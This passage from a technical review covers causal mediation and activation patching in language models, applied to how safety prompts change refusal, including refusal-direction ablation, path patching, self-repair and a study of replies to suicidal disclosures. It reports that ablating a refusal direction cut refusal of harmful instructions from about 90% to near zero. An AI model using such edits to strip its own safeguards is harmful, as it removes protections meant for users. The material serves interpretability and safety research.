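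The two rankings of heads agreed less on this task than on the grammar task, where their correlation was 0.996. In GPT-2 Small, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it replaced all the names. In GPT-2 Medium, the correlation with all the names replaced was 0.15.

Interaction also occurs between components that a researcher patches together. For two components A and B,

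effect of A and B = effect of A + effect of B + cross-interaction

On a task about comparing years, patching one MLP lowered GPT-2 Small's performance by 0.374 and patching another lowered it by 0.517. Patching both lowered it by 1.107, more than the sum of 0.891, because each MLP partly compensated for the loss of the other. Testing them one at a time therefore understated their joint importance. On the names task, the joint effect was smaller than the sum. Patching the 26 heads that earlier researchers had identified as the relevant circuit lowered performance by 4.75, and patching the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44, but patching all 144 lowered it by 3.68 rather than 6.19. The other heads help when the circuit works and push the model towards the wrong name when it does not.

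With more than two components, every subset can have its own cross-interaction. A direction patched at 32 layers has over four billion such terms, so the combined effect can't be worked out from one-layer patches. Patching all 32 layers in one run measures the combined effect directly.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that researchers should report the interaction instead of trying to remove it. If researchers rank heads by the pure effect alone, eight of the nine heads that track the repeated name fall out of the top 26, even though the name-copying heads depend on them. Controlling for every interaction would require searching through combinations of components, which is infeasible in large models. Reporting the interaction takes one more run and lets readers know that a component's effect depends on the prompt.

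This is a good reason to report the interaction, but its sign does not identify the components responsible. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched the main name-copying heads, the effects of three backup heads with negative interactions hardly changed. The effect of another backup head, whose interaction was only −0.07, rose from 0.05 to 0.31. If undoing the shift caused by a safety prompt changes little, a researcher has to patch the shift and the suspected backup together to find out why.

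### How later layers respond to an edit

A directional patch replaces the sum of everything that earlier layers wrote to the residual stream along d at the patched position, and the residual connection carries the new value forward. The prompt can still affect later layers through the part of the same activation perpendicular to d and through activations at other positions. Later layers can read either and write along d again.

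*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports such a recovery in Pythia-70M, a small model. Removing a direction that marks memorised text reduced the signal at the edited layer from 0.643 to 0.161, but the signal had partly recovered two layers later, and the model kept reciting the text. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), after an edit at an early layer removed information about parts of speech, later layers often made it readable again, though much less so when the model could not see the word itself. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) found that additions can fade too, with the projection produced by an injected vector decaying over the following layers. To prevent this, *CircuitSteer* (2026) adds vectors at several successive layers.

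Later components can also compensate for an edit without restoring the projection. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer is ablated, another makes up for part of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same effect when individual heads are ablated, but described it as imperfect and noisy.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a simpler explanation: the compensating components already oppose the signal in the unedited model, and an ablation merely releases that opposition. They asked four models whether statements were true and found one or two neurons per model that carried 53 to 57% of the effect on the verdict. They then varied those neurons' signal λ between 1, its normal value, and −1, its value for the opposite statement. Within that range, a later unit's contribution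 to the verdict followed a straight line:

contribution = a constant + γλ

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later units. The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of them, and 52 of these units opposed the signal. Lines fitted to three values of λ predicted the contributions at two other values with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. The tested units were chosen because their outputs promote or suppress words about truth, so the share of opposing units may not hold more generally.

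If a refusal direction behaves in the same way, later units will compensate for natural shifts as well as for ablation. Suppose a prompt adds 1 to the projection and later units cancel 0.4 of its effect. Undoing the shift then removes a net effect of 0.6. This is the correct total indirect effect, because those units respond to the projection and so are part of the route through it.

### One layer or all layers

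Suppose refusal depends on the projection onto d at the last layer. A safety prompt adds 1 to the projection at layer 10. It also changes a perpendicular feature, which layer 20 uses to add another 4 to the projection.

| Patch in the prompted run | Shift remaining at the last layer | Share of the effect removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0% |
| Layer 10 only | 4 | 20% |
| Every layer | 0 | 100% |

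Both percentages are correct, but they concern different mediators. Patching at layer 10 measures the effect of the early shift, while patching at every layer measures the effect of all shifts along d, including the one that began as a change in something else. If every cause of refusal produces a large projection onto d just before the reply, patching every layer will make nearly the whole effect of any prompt that works appear to pass through d.

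Arditi and colleagues prove that ablating the direction d after every write to the stream is equivalent to replacing each component's output matrix W with W − ddᵀW, so that no component can write along d. An all-layer patch that restores unprompted values similarly overrides whatever each component would have written along d, whether or not that component was responding to the original shift.

However, editing every layer does not always remove a behaviour. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed a direction linked to derailed replies at all 80 layers of a model, because later layers could have restored it after an edit at a single layer. In one half of the data, 14 replies stopped derailing and 2 started. In the other half, 18 stopped and none started. After the edit, 9 replies in the first half and 5 in the second still derailed. The direction came from layer 40, and the same vector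 may not have the same role at other layers. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found that the shift from steering at an early layer reached later layers nearly at right angles to the vectors that worked best there. A researcher who patches many layers should therefore estimate a direction for each one.

Patching layers 1 to 5, then 1 to 10, and so on is more informative than patching just one layer or all of them. If the effect appears only when the patch reaches the last few layers, the projection may reflect a decision the model has already made.

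Heyman and Vandeputte distinguish a prompt's accumulated shift from its local shift. The accumulated shift at a layer is the prompted activation minus the unprompted one for the same text, so it includes everything the prompt has changed up to that layer. To find the local shift, they feed the prompted activations from the layer below into the layer but replace those at the prompt's own tokens with unprompted ones. The resulting difference is what the layer adds by reading the prompt directly. It follows that

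accumulated shift = local shift + the layer's response to the shift it inherited

Steering can be far too strong if it adds the accumulated shift at each layer instead of only the amount added at that layer. If a prompt adds 1 to the projection at each of five layers and the layers otherwise pass it on unchanged, the accumulated shifts are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Adding all of these in one run would move the final projection by 15 instead of 5. A directional patch that resets the projection at each layer to the recorded value avoids this error.

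A one-layer edit can fully reproduce a prompt's effect only if the prompt has no further influence at later layers. In Heyman and Vandeputte's tests of persona traits on Llama-3.2-3B, the best constant vector at one layer scored 57.4 for expressing the trait, compared with 95.8 for vectors at every layer and 91.5 for the prompt, all at the same coherence. The all-layer method also had many more vectors to fit, so the gap can't be attributed to the prompt's later influence alone.

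### Editing single connections

An ordinary patch changes a value for every later component that reads it. Suppose W is the projection on a harmfulness direction and M is the refusal projection at a later layer. A researcher wants to know how much of a safety prompt's effect comes from making a request seem more harmful and thereby raising the refusal projection. Patching M also removes the prompt's direct effect on the refusal projection. Patching W also removes any other influence that perceived harm has on the reply, so W is a recanting witness.

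Path patching solves this by editing a connection instead of a component:

1. Run the model without the prompt and save W(0).
2. Run it with the prompt but set W to W(0). Save the refusal projection that results, M(1, W(0)).
3. Run it with the prompt again, leave W alone, and set the refusal projection to the value from step 2.

The last run gives Y(1, W(1), M(1, W(0))). The difference between this and the ordinary prompted outcome is the effect of the prompt on refusal that passes through perceived harm and then the refusal projection. Geiger and colleagues describe the general procedure in terms of senders, such as W, and receivers, such as M. A researcher can also freeze other components at their unedited values to exclude indirect routes between W and M.

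Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extend this to any set of paths. A network with two layers f₀ and f₁ and residual connections computes

output = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path. Changing one occurrence while holding the other three fixed tests only the corresponding path. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that the result is a deterministic version of Pearl's path-specific effect.

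Heimersheim and Nanda use path patching to separate two mechanisms that ordinary patching cannot distinguish. A component may affect the output through a second component, or it may affect the output directly while the second component receives and amplifies its signal. For a refusal direction, path patching would show whether a later head transmits the shift or only adjusts its strength.

Path patching is precise, but researchers often use it to test incomplete hypotheses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues examined how a two-layer transformer continues repeated sequences. The standard account, in which an early head passes information to later ones, explained 28.2% of the later heads' contribution, and adding more paths raised this to 48.6%. Each additional layer with a residual connection doubles the number of paths, so nobody can test them all in a large model. Path patching is most useful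 once ordinary patches have narrowed the search to a few components.

### The reply as a mediator

Each token a model generates becomes part of the input for the next. If a safety prompt changes the first word of a reply from "Sure" to "Sorry", every later activation will differ, even if the prompt has no further influence. The opening words are therefore a recanting witness for any projection later in the reply.

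The prompted and unprompted replies soon differ, so a patch that continues during the reply has no matching positions to copy from. One solution is to run an unprompted copy of the model in parallel, feed it the words that the patched run has generated so far, and insert the copy's projection into the patched run at each step. Heyman and Vandeputte compute their shifts on shared text in this way. Such a patch removes the prompt's influence on the projection at each token but keeps the influence of the words already written. It therefore measures a narrower effect than inserting the projections from a separate unprompted reply would, if the two replies could be aligned.

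Conversations with several turns have the same problem. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) ablated a direction throughout a dialogue, which also changed how models answered the initial question. It therefore compared later turns only on questions that the model had answered correctly both with and without the ablation. This makes the starting points comparable, but the result applies only to those questions. Starting the ablation after the first answer would avoid the need to select questions this way.

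Text is an easier mediator to work with than an activation in one respect, because a researcher can insert any reply word for word. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) split the effect of a hint on a model's answer into a direct part and a part that passes through its written reasoning. The part through the reasoning was often clearly nonzero, even when the reasoning never mentioned the hint. A safety prompt could similarly act through written reasoning that never mentions the prompt. However, inserted text can be unnatural if the model would almost never have written it under the condition where it is inserted.

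The choice of outcome determines how much of this influence an experiment includes. Suppose a safety prompt raises the chance that a reply opens with a refusal from 20% to 80%. With or without the prompt, 95% of replies that open with a refusal also end as refusals, compared with 5% of other replies. The prompt then raises the share of replies that end as refusals from 23% to 77%.

| Outcome | What it estimates | Effect in the example |
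|---|---|---|
| First token | The effect on how the reply opens | 60 points |
| Fixed continuation | The effect on later tokens that does not pass through earlier text | 0 points |
| Free generation | The effect on the complete reply, including through its own text | 54 points |

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) uses a first-token outcome, comparing the scores of the most probable refusal token and the most probable compliance token. Some models write a block of reasoning first, which the study had to remove before classifying their replies. The first token can also mislead because suppressing an answer is easier than producing a refusal. Liu and colleagues added the average shift from answering to refusing to Qwen2.5-7B. Half the shift's normal size was enough to stop the model from answering, but explicit refusals reached 84% only at twice the normal size.

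With a fixed continuation, the researcher gives both runs the same reply and compares the probabilities they assign to each token. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses this method to separate changes inside a model from differences in sampled text. The result is a controlled direct effect with the text held fixed, so it depends on which text the researcher chooses. For example, a prompt might have no effect when the reply opens with a refusal but a large effect when it begins to help.

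Free generation gives the refusal rate that users encounter and can capture reversals that looking only at the first token would miss. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) steered models off topic and found that, while the steering was still active, Llama-3.3-70B explicitly interrupted itself and returned to the question in 3.8% of cases. Recent on-topic words did not fully explain why it then stayed on topic.

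A further run can help separate the effect of the text from the effect of the edit. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) feeds steered text back into the model without any edit and measures the activations again. For a safety prompt, a researcher could take the first 20 tokens of a patched reply, remove the patch, and let the model continue. If the model still refuses as often as it does with the patch, the patch affects refusal through the opening words, and the projection later in the reply adds little.

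## Evidence from real safety prompts

Estimating both indirect effects of a safety prompt requires two interventions: adding the shift it causes in the representation when the prompt is absent, and removing that shift when the prompt is present. Goel and colleagues did both with their clinicians' protocol for replying to people who disclose suicidal thoughts, so their results are enough to calculate how much of the protocol's effect on refusal and on the safety of replies passes through the refusal direction.

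### The protocol and the replies

Eight models received posts from three sources: 1,504 from the Reddit forum r/SuicideWatch, 1,500 from SH-Detection, a dataset for detecting self-harm, and 243 self-harm posts from X-Sensitive, a collection of X posts annotated for sensitive content. The baseline prompt asked for a kind, clear and helpful reply. The other three prompts added labels describing the post, the protocol, or both. For Reddit posts, the labels named themes such as loneliness or self-hate. For the other posts, they indicated only that annotators had found self-harm.

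The protocol distinguishes crisis, elevated and standard levels of concern. In a crisis, the model should express concern for the person's safety, acknowledge their distress, give emergency contacts and encourage them to reach someone they trust. It should not offer general advice. The model has to choose the level unless the prompt includes labels that determine it.

GPT-5-nano, another language model, judged every reply without being told which model or prompt had produced it. It counted a reply as a refusal if the reply explicitly refused, only sent the person elsewhere, or offered only generic sympathy that would fit almost any post. A reply that engaged with the post and also recommended a helpline did not count as a refusal. To measure risk, the judge answered 29 yes-or-no questions about inattention to danger, bias, inaccurate information, uncritical agreement and overconfidence, and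 a reply counted as risky if the judge flagged at least one item.

| Prompt, Reddit posts | Phi-4-mini: refusal | Phi-4-mini: risky | Llama-3.1-8B: refusal | Llama-3.1-8B: risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 21.5% | 49.3% | 12.9% | 55.5% |
| Labels only | 18.6% | 59.4% | 1.2% | 71.8% |
| Protocol only | 10.7% | 5.2% | 1.4% | 2.6% |
| Labels and protocol | 0.7% | 3.0% | 0.1% | 2.7% |

Labels alone nearly eliminated refusal in Llama but made its replies riskier. On Reddit posts, labels alone raised risk significantly in four of the eight models and lowered it significantly in none. The protocol alone reduced risk significantly in 22 of 24 combinations of model and dataset, and the protocol with labels did so in all 24. Since a prompt can make a model refuse less and give riskier replies, refusal and risk need separate mediation analyses.

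### Removing and restoring the shift

Goel and colleagues edited activations in Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, the two models that refused most often. For each model, they computed a refusal direction as the difference in mean activations between 255 harmful and 255 harmless instructions, none of which mentioned suicide or self-harm. On other harmful instructions, Phi-4-mini refused 95% of the time before ablation of this direction and 12% afterwards, while Llama's refusal rate dropped from 87% to 2%. Ablating a random direction changed almost nothing.

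The direction was also related to refusal of the posts. When comparing a post that the model explicitly refused with one that it engaged with, the refused post had the higher projection onto the direction 73 to 90% of the time in Phi-4-mini, depending on the dataset, and 88 to 93% of the time in Llama. Ablating the direction lowered Phi-4-mini's refusal rate on Reddit posts from 35.3% to 18.6% but raised the share of risky replies from 44.7% to 71.4%.

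To test the guidance itself, they measured how much it lowered the average projection at one layer, and called this amount g. On Reddit posts, g was 7.72 in Phi-4-mini and 1.36 in Llama. Subtracting g in baseline runs and adding it back in guided runs gives four conditions:

- baseline, which is Y(0, M(0))
- baseline minus g, which approximates Y(0, M(1))
- guided, which is Y(1, M(1))
- guided plus g, which approximates Y(1, M(0))

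"Guided" means labels and protocol together for Reddit posts, but the protocol alone for SH-Detection and X-Sensitive. The treatment therefore differs between datasets.

These experiments used every post that the unedited model had refused in a first run and an equal number that it had engaged with. For Phi-4-mini, this gave 646 Reddit posts. When the unedited model was given the same posts again, it refused 35.3% of them, down from 50%. This second run is the baseline below.

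### The decomposition for Phi-4-mini

Goel and colleagues report the four rates for each outcome. The effects in the lower half of this table are differences between those rates, in percentage points, and do not appear in their paper.

| Phi-4-mini, Reddit posts | Any refusal | Risky replies | Replies that name the suicide risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 35.3% | 44.7% | 49.8% |
| Baseline minus g | 15.2% | 57.4% | 50.0% |
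| Guided | 1.7% | 2.9% | 100.0% |
| Guided plus g | 10.5% | 3.7% | 99.8% |
| Total effect | −33.6 | −41.8 | +50.2 |
| Pure indirect effect | −20.1 | +12.7 | +0.2 |
| Pure direct effect | −24.8 | −41.0 | +50.0 |
| Mediated interaction | +11.3 | −13.5 | 0.0 |
| Total indirect effect | −8.8 | −0.8 | +0.2 |

The guidance lowers refusal partly through this direction. Removing g without the guidance produced 60% of the total effect, and restoring g under the guidance reversed 26% of it. Equal shifts along a random direction did much less, lowering baseline refusal only to 32.8% and leaving guided refusal at 1.1%.

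The positive interaction in percentage points suggests that the shift and the rest of the guidance are partly redundant, while in log-odds the two reinforce each other. The four average refusal rates convert to log-odds of −0.61, −1.72, −4.06 and −2.14, which gives a total effect of −3.45 and an interaction of −0.80. The pure indirect effect is −1.11, or 32% of the total instead of 60%, and the total indirect effect is −1.91, or 55% instead of 26%. The guided rate is based on about 11 refusals, so its log-odds are imprecise. Still, the redundancy in percentage points could arise only because refusal cannot fall below zero.

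Almost none of the fall in risk passes through the direction g. Removing g made Phi-4-mini refuse less and give more risky replies. Some of that increase probably came from disturbing the model's activations, because a random shift also raised risk, to 50.0%. Restoring g under the guidance raised risk by only 0.8 points, and a random shift raised it by 0.5 points.

The protocol may explain this result. It tells the model to address the person's safety, and every guided reply named the risk of suicide or self-harm, as the last column of the table shows. Restoring g hardly changed this. Across all Reddit posts, the judge flagged 46.4% of Phi-4-mini's baseline replies for inattention and 6.4% for inaccurate information. With labels and the protocol, these rates fell to 1.3% and 1.5%, so most of the improvement was in attention to danger, which the protocol explicitly requires.

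This overlap between the instructions and the scoring makes the 41-point direct effect harder to interpret, because a model that follows the protocol will almost automatically satisfy several of the judge's questions. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their measures do not show whether a person in distress would find a reply supportive or seek help because of it.

The refusals also changed. In the guided runs with g restored, 10.5% of replies were refusals, but only 0.2% of replies failed to name the risk, so nearly all the refusals must have named it. At baseline, half of all replies did not. A refusal rate alone would not distinguish a bare "I can't help with that" from one that names the risk.

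### Different posts and a different model

The same calculation gives quite different results elsewhere. All the figures below concern any refusal, and the effects are again in percentage points.

| | Phi-4-mini, SH-Detection | Phi-4-mini, X-Sensitive | Llama, Reddit | Llama, SH-Detection | Llama, X-Sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 37.4% | 39.9% | 34.0% | 29.6% | 39.1% |
| Baseline minus g | 16.3% | 24.6% | 14.9% | 16.9% | 23.9% |
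| Guided | 18.5% | 21.7% | 0.5% | 1.8% | 3.3% |
| Guided plus g | 47.0% | 52.9% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Total effect | −18.9 | −18.2 | −33.5 | −27.8 | −35.8 |
| Pure indirect effect | −21.1 | −15.3 | −19.1 | −12.7 | −15.2 |
| Pure direct effect | +9.6 | +13.0 | −33.5 | −28.9 | −38.0 |
| Mediated interaction | −7.4 | −15.9 | +19.1 | +13.8 | +17.4 |
| Total indirect effect | −28.5 | −31.2 | 0.0 | +1.1 | +2.2 |

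On SH-Detection, the mediated share of the fall in Phi-4-mini's refusal rate is 112% measured by the pure indirect effect and 151% by the total indirect effect. Both shares exceed 100% because the direct effect has the opposite sign. With g restored, the guided model refused 47.0% of posts, more than it did without guidance.

One explanation is that the rest of the protocol makes refusal more likely while the shift makes it less likely. The protocol tells the model that it cannot replace a clinician or crisis care, and forbids coping exercises and problem-solving in a crisis. The edit could also have added more to some activations than the guidance had removed. The four averages are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

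The random control adds to the uncertainty, because adding a random shift of the same size to the guided runs on SH-Detection lowered refusal from 18.5% to 6.5%. The guided model was evidently sensitive to disturbance on these posts, although g and the random shift had opposite effects. The risk result is closer to the one on Reddit. The four risk rates on SH-Detection were 35.3%, 44.4%, 4.8% and 9.6%, so restoring g reversed only 4.8 points of a 30.5-point improvement.

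Some of the contrast with Reddit may come from the labels. When Phi-4-mini answered all the Reddit posts, its refusal rate was 10.7% with the protocol alone and 0.7% with the labels and protocol together. The Reddit decomposition therefore describes a stronger treatment than was used on the other datasets. Running both versions of the guidance on the same posts would show how much this difference in treatment matters.

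In Llama, removing g reduced baseline refusal on all three datasets, but restoring it under the guidance never increased refusal. On Reddit, the shift accounts for 57% of the effect when estimated from the baseline edit alone, but none when estimated from the guided edit alone. This resembles the threshold case in which either change is enough. Larger doses of the direction could still induce refusal in the guided model, and the largest of three fixed doses raised it to 23.0% on Reddit posts and 70.0% on X-Sensitive. The natural shift was apparently too small to overcome the guidance's other effects.

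Goel and colleagues write that random shifts had effects in Llama comparable to those of g. Their figures support this for explicit refusal, but not for refusal in general:

| Llama, Reddit posts | Explicit refusal | Other refusal | Any refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.6% | 15.4% | 34.0% |
| Baseline minus g | 6.2% | 8.7% | 14.9% |
| Baseline with a random shift | 7.7% | 24.0% | 31.7% |

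The random shift mostly replaced explicit refusals with indirect ones, such as referrals or generic sympathy. Removing g reduced both kinds. Searching only for phrases such as "I can't help" would have made the two edits look almost equivalent.

### Limits of the average shift

The edits give every post the same g, so they cannot reproduce each post's own shift, which matters if refusal depends on a threshold. Goel and colleagues also measured g at the last token of the prompt but applied it at every position. The guidance may have moved the projection by a different amount at other tokens, or in the opposite direction. Adding 7 at a position where the guidance had removed only 2 would leave the projection 5 higher than at baseline, which could produce the extra refusals on SH-Detection and X-Sensitive.

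They edited a single layer, so any shift that the guidance caused at later layers independently of that layer counts as part of the direct effect. Editing the guided run is still a sensible way to test the narrower question of what happens at that layer. Heyman and Vandeputte likewise recommend changing one layer at a time in an otherwise prompted run, because activations can match those a prompt produces without showing how the prompt works at that layer.

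Another problem is that Goel and colleagues chose layer 16 in Phi-4-mini partly because its projections predicted refusals of suicidal disclosures. They repeated the Reddit experiment at layer 21, which they had selected using only general instructions. Removing g there lowered refusal from 35.3% to 18.7%, but a random shift produced two thirds of that drop, lowering refusal to 24.0%. Restoring g raised guided refusal from 1.7% to 8.2%, while a random shift raised it only to 2.0%. The evidence that restoring g raises refusal is therefore more robust than the estimate of how much removing g lowers it on its own.

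Large additions along the direction can also make replies degenerate, meaning very repetitive or largely non-alphabetic. On SH-Detection, the smallest fixed dose raised Phi-4-mini's guided refusal to 49.5%, close to the 47.0% from restoring g, but made 16.5% of replies degenerate. The largest dose made 68.5% degenerate. The results for g do not include a count of degenerate replies, so it would be worth reading those replies before treating the 47.0% as a refusal rate.

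The model had refused half the posts in each sample, so the effects in percentage points do not apply to disclosures in general. Across the full set of Reddit posts, labels and protocol lowered Phi-4-mini's refusal rate by 20.8 points, compared with 33.6 in the enriched sample. Results reported separately for posts the model had refused and posts it had engaged with could be weighted to match the full set.

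The judge, GPT-5-nano, is another source of error. It did not receive the prompt, but guided replies often follow a recognisable pattern and mention the same helpline, so it could still distinguish the conditions. Every estimate also has sampling error, and small components such as the 0.8-point effect on risk could easily be zero.

### How many layers a safety prompt alters

Usama and Chang approached safety prompts from the other end, by measuring how much they change a model's activations overall. They used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pattern of differences between tokens. Let X̄ be the matrix of a layer's activations without the system prompt, with one row per token and the average row subtracted, and let Ȳ be the same matrix with the prompt. Then

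CKA = ‖ȲᵀX̄‖² / (‖X̄ᵀX̄‖ ‖ȲᵀȲ‖)

A score of 1 means the pattern is unchanged apart from rotation and overall scale. A layer counted as altered if its average score over 100 queries was below 0.95. The earlier averages, 7.3% of layers altered for safety prompts and 50.3% for persona prompts, come from the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The gap was also large in bigger models, with 9.1% for safety prompts and 81.5% for persona prompts in LLaMA-3.1-70B, and 5.1% and 33.0% in Qwen-2.5-72B.

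They conclude that models encode safety instructions but do not act on them deeply, and that this explains why jailbreaks work. The measurements do not support such a strong conclusion. Suppose three tokens have refusal projections of 2, 4 and 6, and a safety prompt adds 5 to each, making them 7, 9 and 11. CKA subtracts the average, which leaves −2, 0 and 2 in both cases, so it cannot detect the change.

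Goel and colleagues made an edit of this form. They subtracted the same vector at every token of one layer, and Phi-4-mini's refusal of Reddit posts fell by more than half. The CKA score between the edited and unedited activations at that layer would be exactly 1, so a score near 1 doesn't rule out a large effect on refusal.

The 0.95 threshold also misses smaller changes. When Usama and Chang compared activations under identical prompts, the average score was 0.997, with a standard deviation of 0.003. A layer that scored 0.96 would be well outside this range but still count as unaltered. They also show that the loss in similarity grows with the square of the change, so a change half as large lowers the score only about a quarter as much.

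Another of their experiments suggests that safety prompts do produce a consistent shift. They trained classifiers to identify a system prompt's category from the difference between prompted and unprompted activations. The classifiers averaged 97.8% accuracy, compared with 21% by chance. Safety prompts made up 400 of the 1,900 examples, so the classifiers would have recognised about 90% of them even if every error had involved a safety prompt. Usama and Chang interpret this as information that the model encodes without restructuring its computation. A shift shared by all tokens would also produce both high classifier accuracy and high CKA.

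They also found that the safety prompts and a permissive prompt, "You have no restrictions. Answer any question freely", changed the model's layers in almost the same pattern, with a mean correlation of 0.997. They infer from this that restrictive and permissive instructions use identical pathways. But CKA measures the size of a change, not its direction. If one prompt raised the refusal projection and the other lowered it by the same amount, the two CKA profiles could match perfectly. Their 7.3% figure for safety prompts includes this permissive prompt.

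Usama and Chang tested their layers causally, but with an outcome unrelated to safety. On ten requests for Python code, they replaced the activations of the five most altered layers with unprompted ones and measured the share of output lines that looked like code. They then did the same for the five least altered layers. The most altered layers had the larger effect in 16 of 17 models. This shows that layers with low CKA scores can matter for the format of a reply, but it leaves open whether layers with high scores matter for refusal, because nobody patched them while the models answered harmful requests.

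### Recognising harm and being ready to refuse

Zheng and colleagues had earlier asked whether safety prompts help models recognise harmful requests or make them more likely to refuse. They paired harmful and harmless questions that used the same verb, such as how to construct a false narrative and how to construct a sturdy bridge, so that the verb alone would not distinguish them. They then plotted the models' activations along the two dimensions in which these varied most. The two groups were already largely separate without a safety prompt, and adding one moved both towards refusal without noticeably separating them further.

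Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate accuracy from bias, allows a similar comparison of behaviour. Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, F the share of harmless requests that it refuses, and z the function that converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Then

- discriminability: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- criterion: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

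A higher d′ means that refusals separate harmful from harmless requests better, and a lower c means that the model refuses more readily. In one of Zheng and colleagues' models, vicuna-v1.5, the default safety prompt reduced compliance with harmful questions from 21% to 5% and raised refusal of harmless ones from 1% to 8%. If non-compliance counts as refusal, d′ goes from 3.13 to 3.05 and c from 0.76 to −0.12. The pattern is the same for codellama-instruct, where d′ goes from 3.31 to 3.17 and c from −0.10 to −0.74. These are rough estimates from 100 questions of each kind. Most of the other models refused none of the harmless questions without a safety prompt, so their d′ is hard to estimate.

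*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* applied this analysis to 13 more recent models, using system prompts with different priorities. The average c was 0.302 with prompts that emphasised refusal and 0.553 with prompts that emphasised answering, and it was lower with the refusal prompts in every model. Making the instructions more explicit and adding a default for uncertain cases lowered c from 0.506 to 0.363 but hardly changed d′, which went from 2.36 to 2.41. These figures rely on automated labels, and a human rater agreed with the label on only 72 of 105 replies. Most disagreements concerned safe partial help. The study tested three of the models on only 28 to 30 requests each.

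Zheng and colleagues then trained safety prompts, which is a kind of intervention. They replaced the words of a prompt with adjustable vectors and optimised these to move harmful questions along the refusal direction and harmless ones against it. Average compliance on AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, fell from 10.3% with the original default prompt to 1.4%, and refusal of new harmless questions fell from 7.1% to 2.0%. When they removed the part of the training objective that used the refusal direction, compliance was 10.0%.

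Moving activations along that direction was therefore a useful training target. But the direction came from the activation that directly determines the first word of the reply, so any successful training method would have to change that activation. The experiment shows that a prompt designed to move the projection can improve refusal, but it does not show how the original, human-written prompts work.

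Zhao and colleagues later found that harmfulness and refusal are clearest at different tokens, which also weakens the conclusion that safety prompts do not improve recognition of harm. Zheng and colleagues measured only the last token of the whole prompt, where activations mainly reflect the decision to refuse. A safety prompt could have improved the model's recognition of harm at an earlier token without making harmful and harmless queries easier to separate at the last one.

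Goel and colleagues also computed their direction at the last token of the whole prompt, which supports interpreting it as a readiness to refuse. The replies fit this interpretation better in Phi-4-mini than in Llama. Removing g from baseline runs on Reddit barely changed how often Phi-4-mini's replies named the suicide risk. In Llama, it reduced the share of replies that named the risk from 73.7% to 61.6%, while a random shift raised it to 81.7%. The direction in Llama may therefore also carry information about danger.

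## Sensitivity analysis

When Goel and colleagues subtracted the guidance's average shift from unguided runs, Phi-4-mini's refusals of Reddit posts fell by 20.1 percentage points. Treating this drop as a pure indirect effect assumes that the edit only moved the projection, which is unlikely to be exactly true. A sensitivity analysis measures how far such an assumption would have to be from true to change the conclusion. The researcher expresses the size of the error as a number, recalculates the effect for a range of values, and finds the value at which the effect disappears. Readers can then judge whether an error of that size is plausible.

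The parameter to vary in a sensitivity analysis depends on the study. If researchers have only measured activations, the main doubt is about confounding between the projection and refusal, but if they have patched the activations, the main doubt is about what else the patch changed.

### Correlated errors

For measurement-only studies, Imai and colleagues derived a method in 2010 from the linear regressions that many researchers already use. It relaxes the part of sequential ignorability that treats the projection as random among comparable requests:

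1. Fit Y = α₁ + β₁T + ε₁ and M = α₂ + β₂T + ε₂ to the recorded outcomes and projections.
2. Calculate the standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ of the two sets of residuals, and the correlation ρ̃ between them.
3. Choose a value for ρ, the correlation between ε₂ and the error ε₃ in the full outcome model, Y = α₃ + β₃T + γM + ε₃.
4. Calculate the indirect effect that this value implies:

indirect effect = (β₂σ₁/σ₂) × [ρ̃ − ρ√((1 − ρ̃²)/(1 − ρ²))]

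5. Repeat for other values of ρ.

Under sequential ignorability, ρ is 0. If the models omit a request's harmfulness, it enters both error terms and makes ρ positive. The indirect effect is zero when ρ = ρ̃, because confounding then explains all of the residual association between projection and refusal.

Suppose a safety prompt raises the projection by 2, the residual standard deviations are 3 for a refusal score in log-odds and 2 for the projection, and ρ̃ is 0.5. The factor in front of the bracket is then 2 × 3/2 = 3.

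| ρ | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect effect | 2.03 | 1.50 | 0.97 | 0.37 | 0 | −0.45 |

Imai and colleagues also express the correlation between errors in terms of variance, which is easier to picture. If a single confounder causes the correlation, ρ² is the share of the projection's unexplained variance that the confounder accounts for, multiplied by the same share for the outcome. A confounder that accounted for half of each, as harmfulness easily could, would give ρ = 0.5 and remove the whole effect in the example.

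Researchers cannot choose ρ from the data. Imai and colleagues prove that every value between −1 and 1 fits the data equally well, and that the implied effect can be any number. Researchers can look for a plausible range by leaving out each measured confounder in turn and seeing how far the estimate moves, as *Perceived emotional support* does in a study of British adolescents. For a safety prompt, they could leave out the harmfulness rating. This works only if the unmeasured confounders are no stronger than the measured ones.

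In the experiment on news reports about a Klan rally, the estimated effect through concern for public order was −0.510 on the tolerance scale, and it reached zero at ρ = −0.68. Allowing for sampling error, the result became inconclusive at ρ = −0.49. The most obvious confounder, conservatism, would probably raise both concern for order and tolerance of the Klan, which would make ρ positive and the true effect more negative than the estimate. By contrast, *Assessing the Mediating Role of Internal Migration in Bushfire‐Related Changes*, a study of where Australian doctors work, reported estimates that reached zero at a ρ of only about 0.10.

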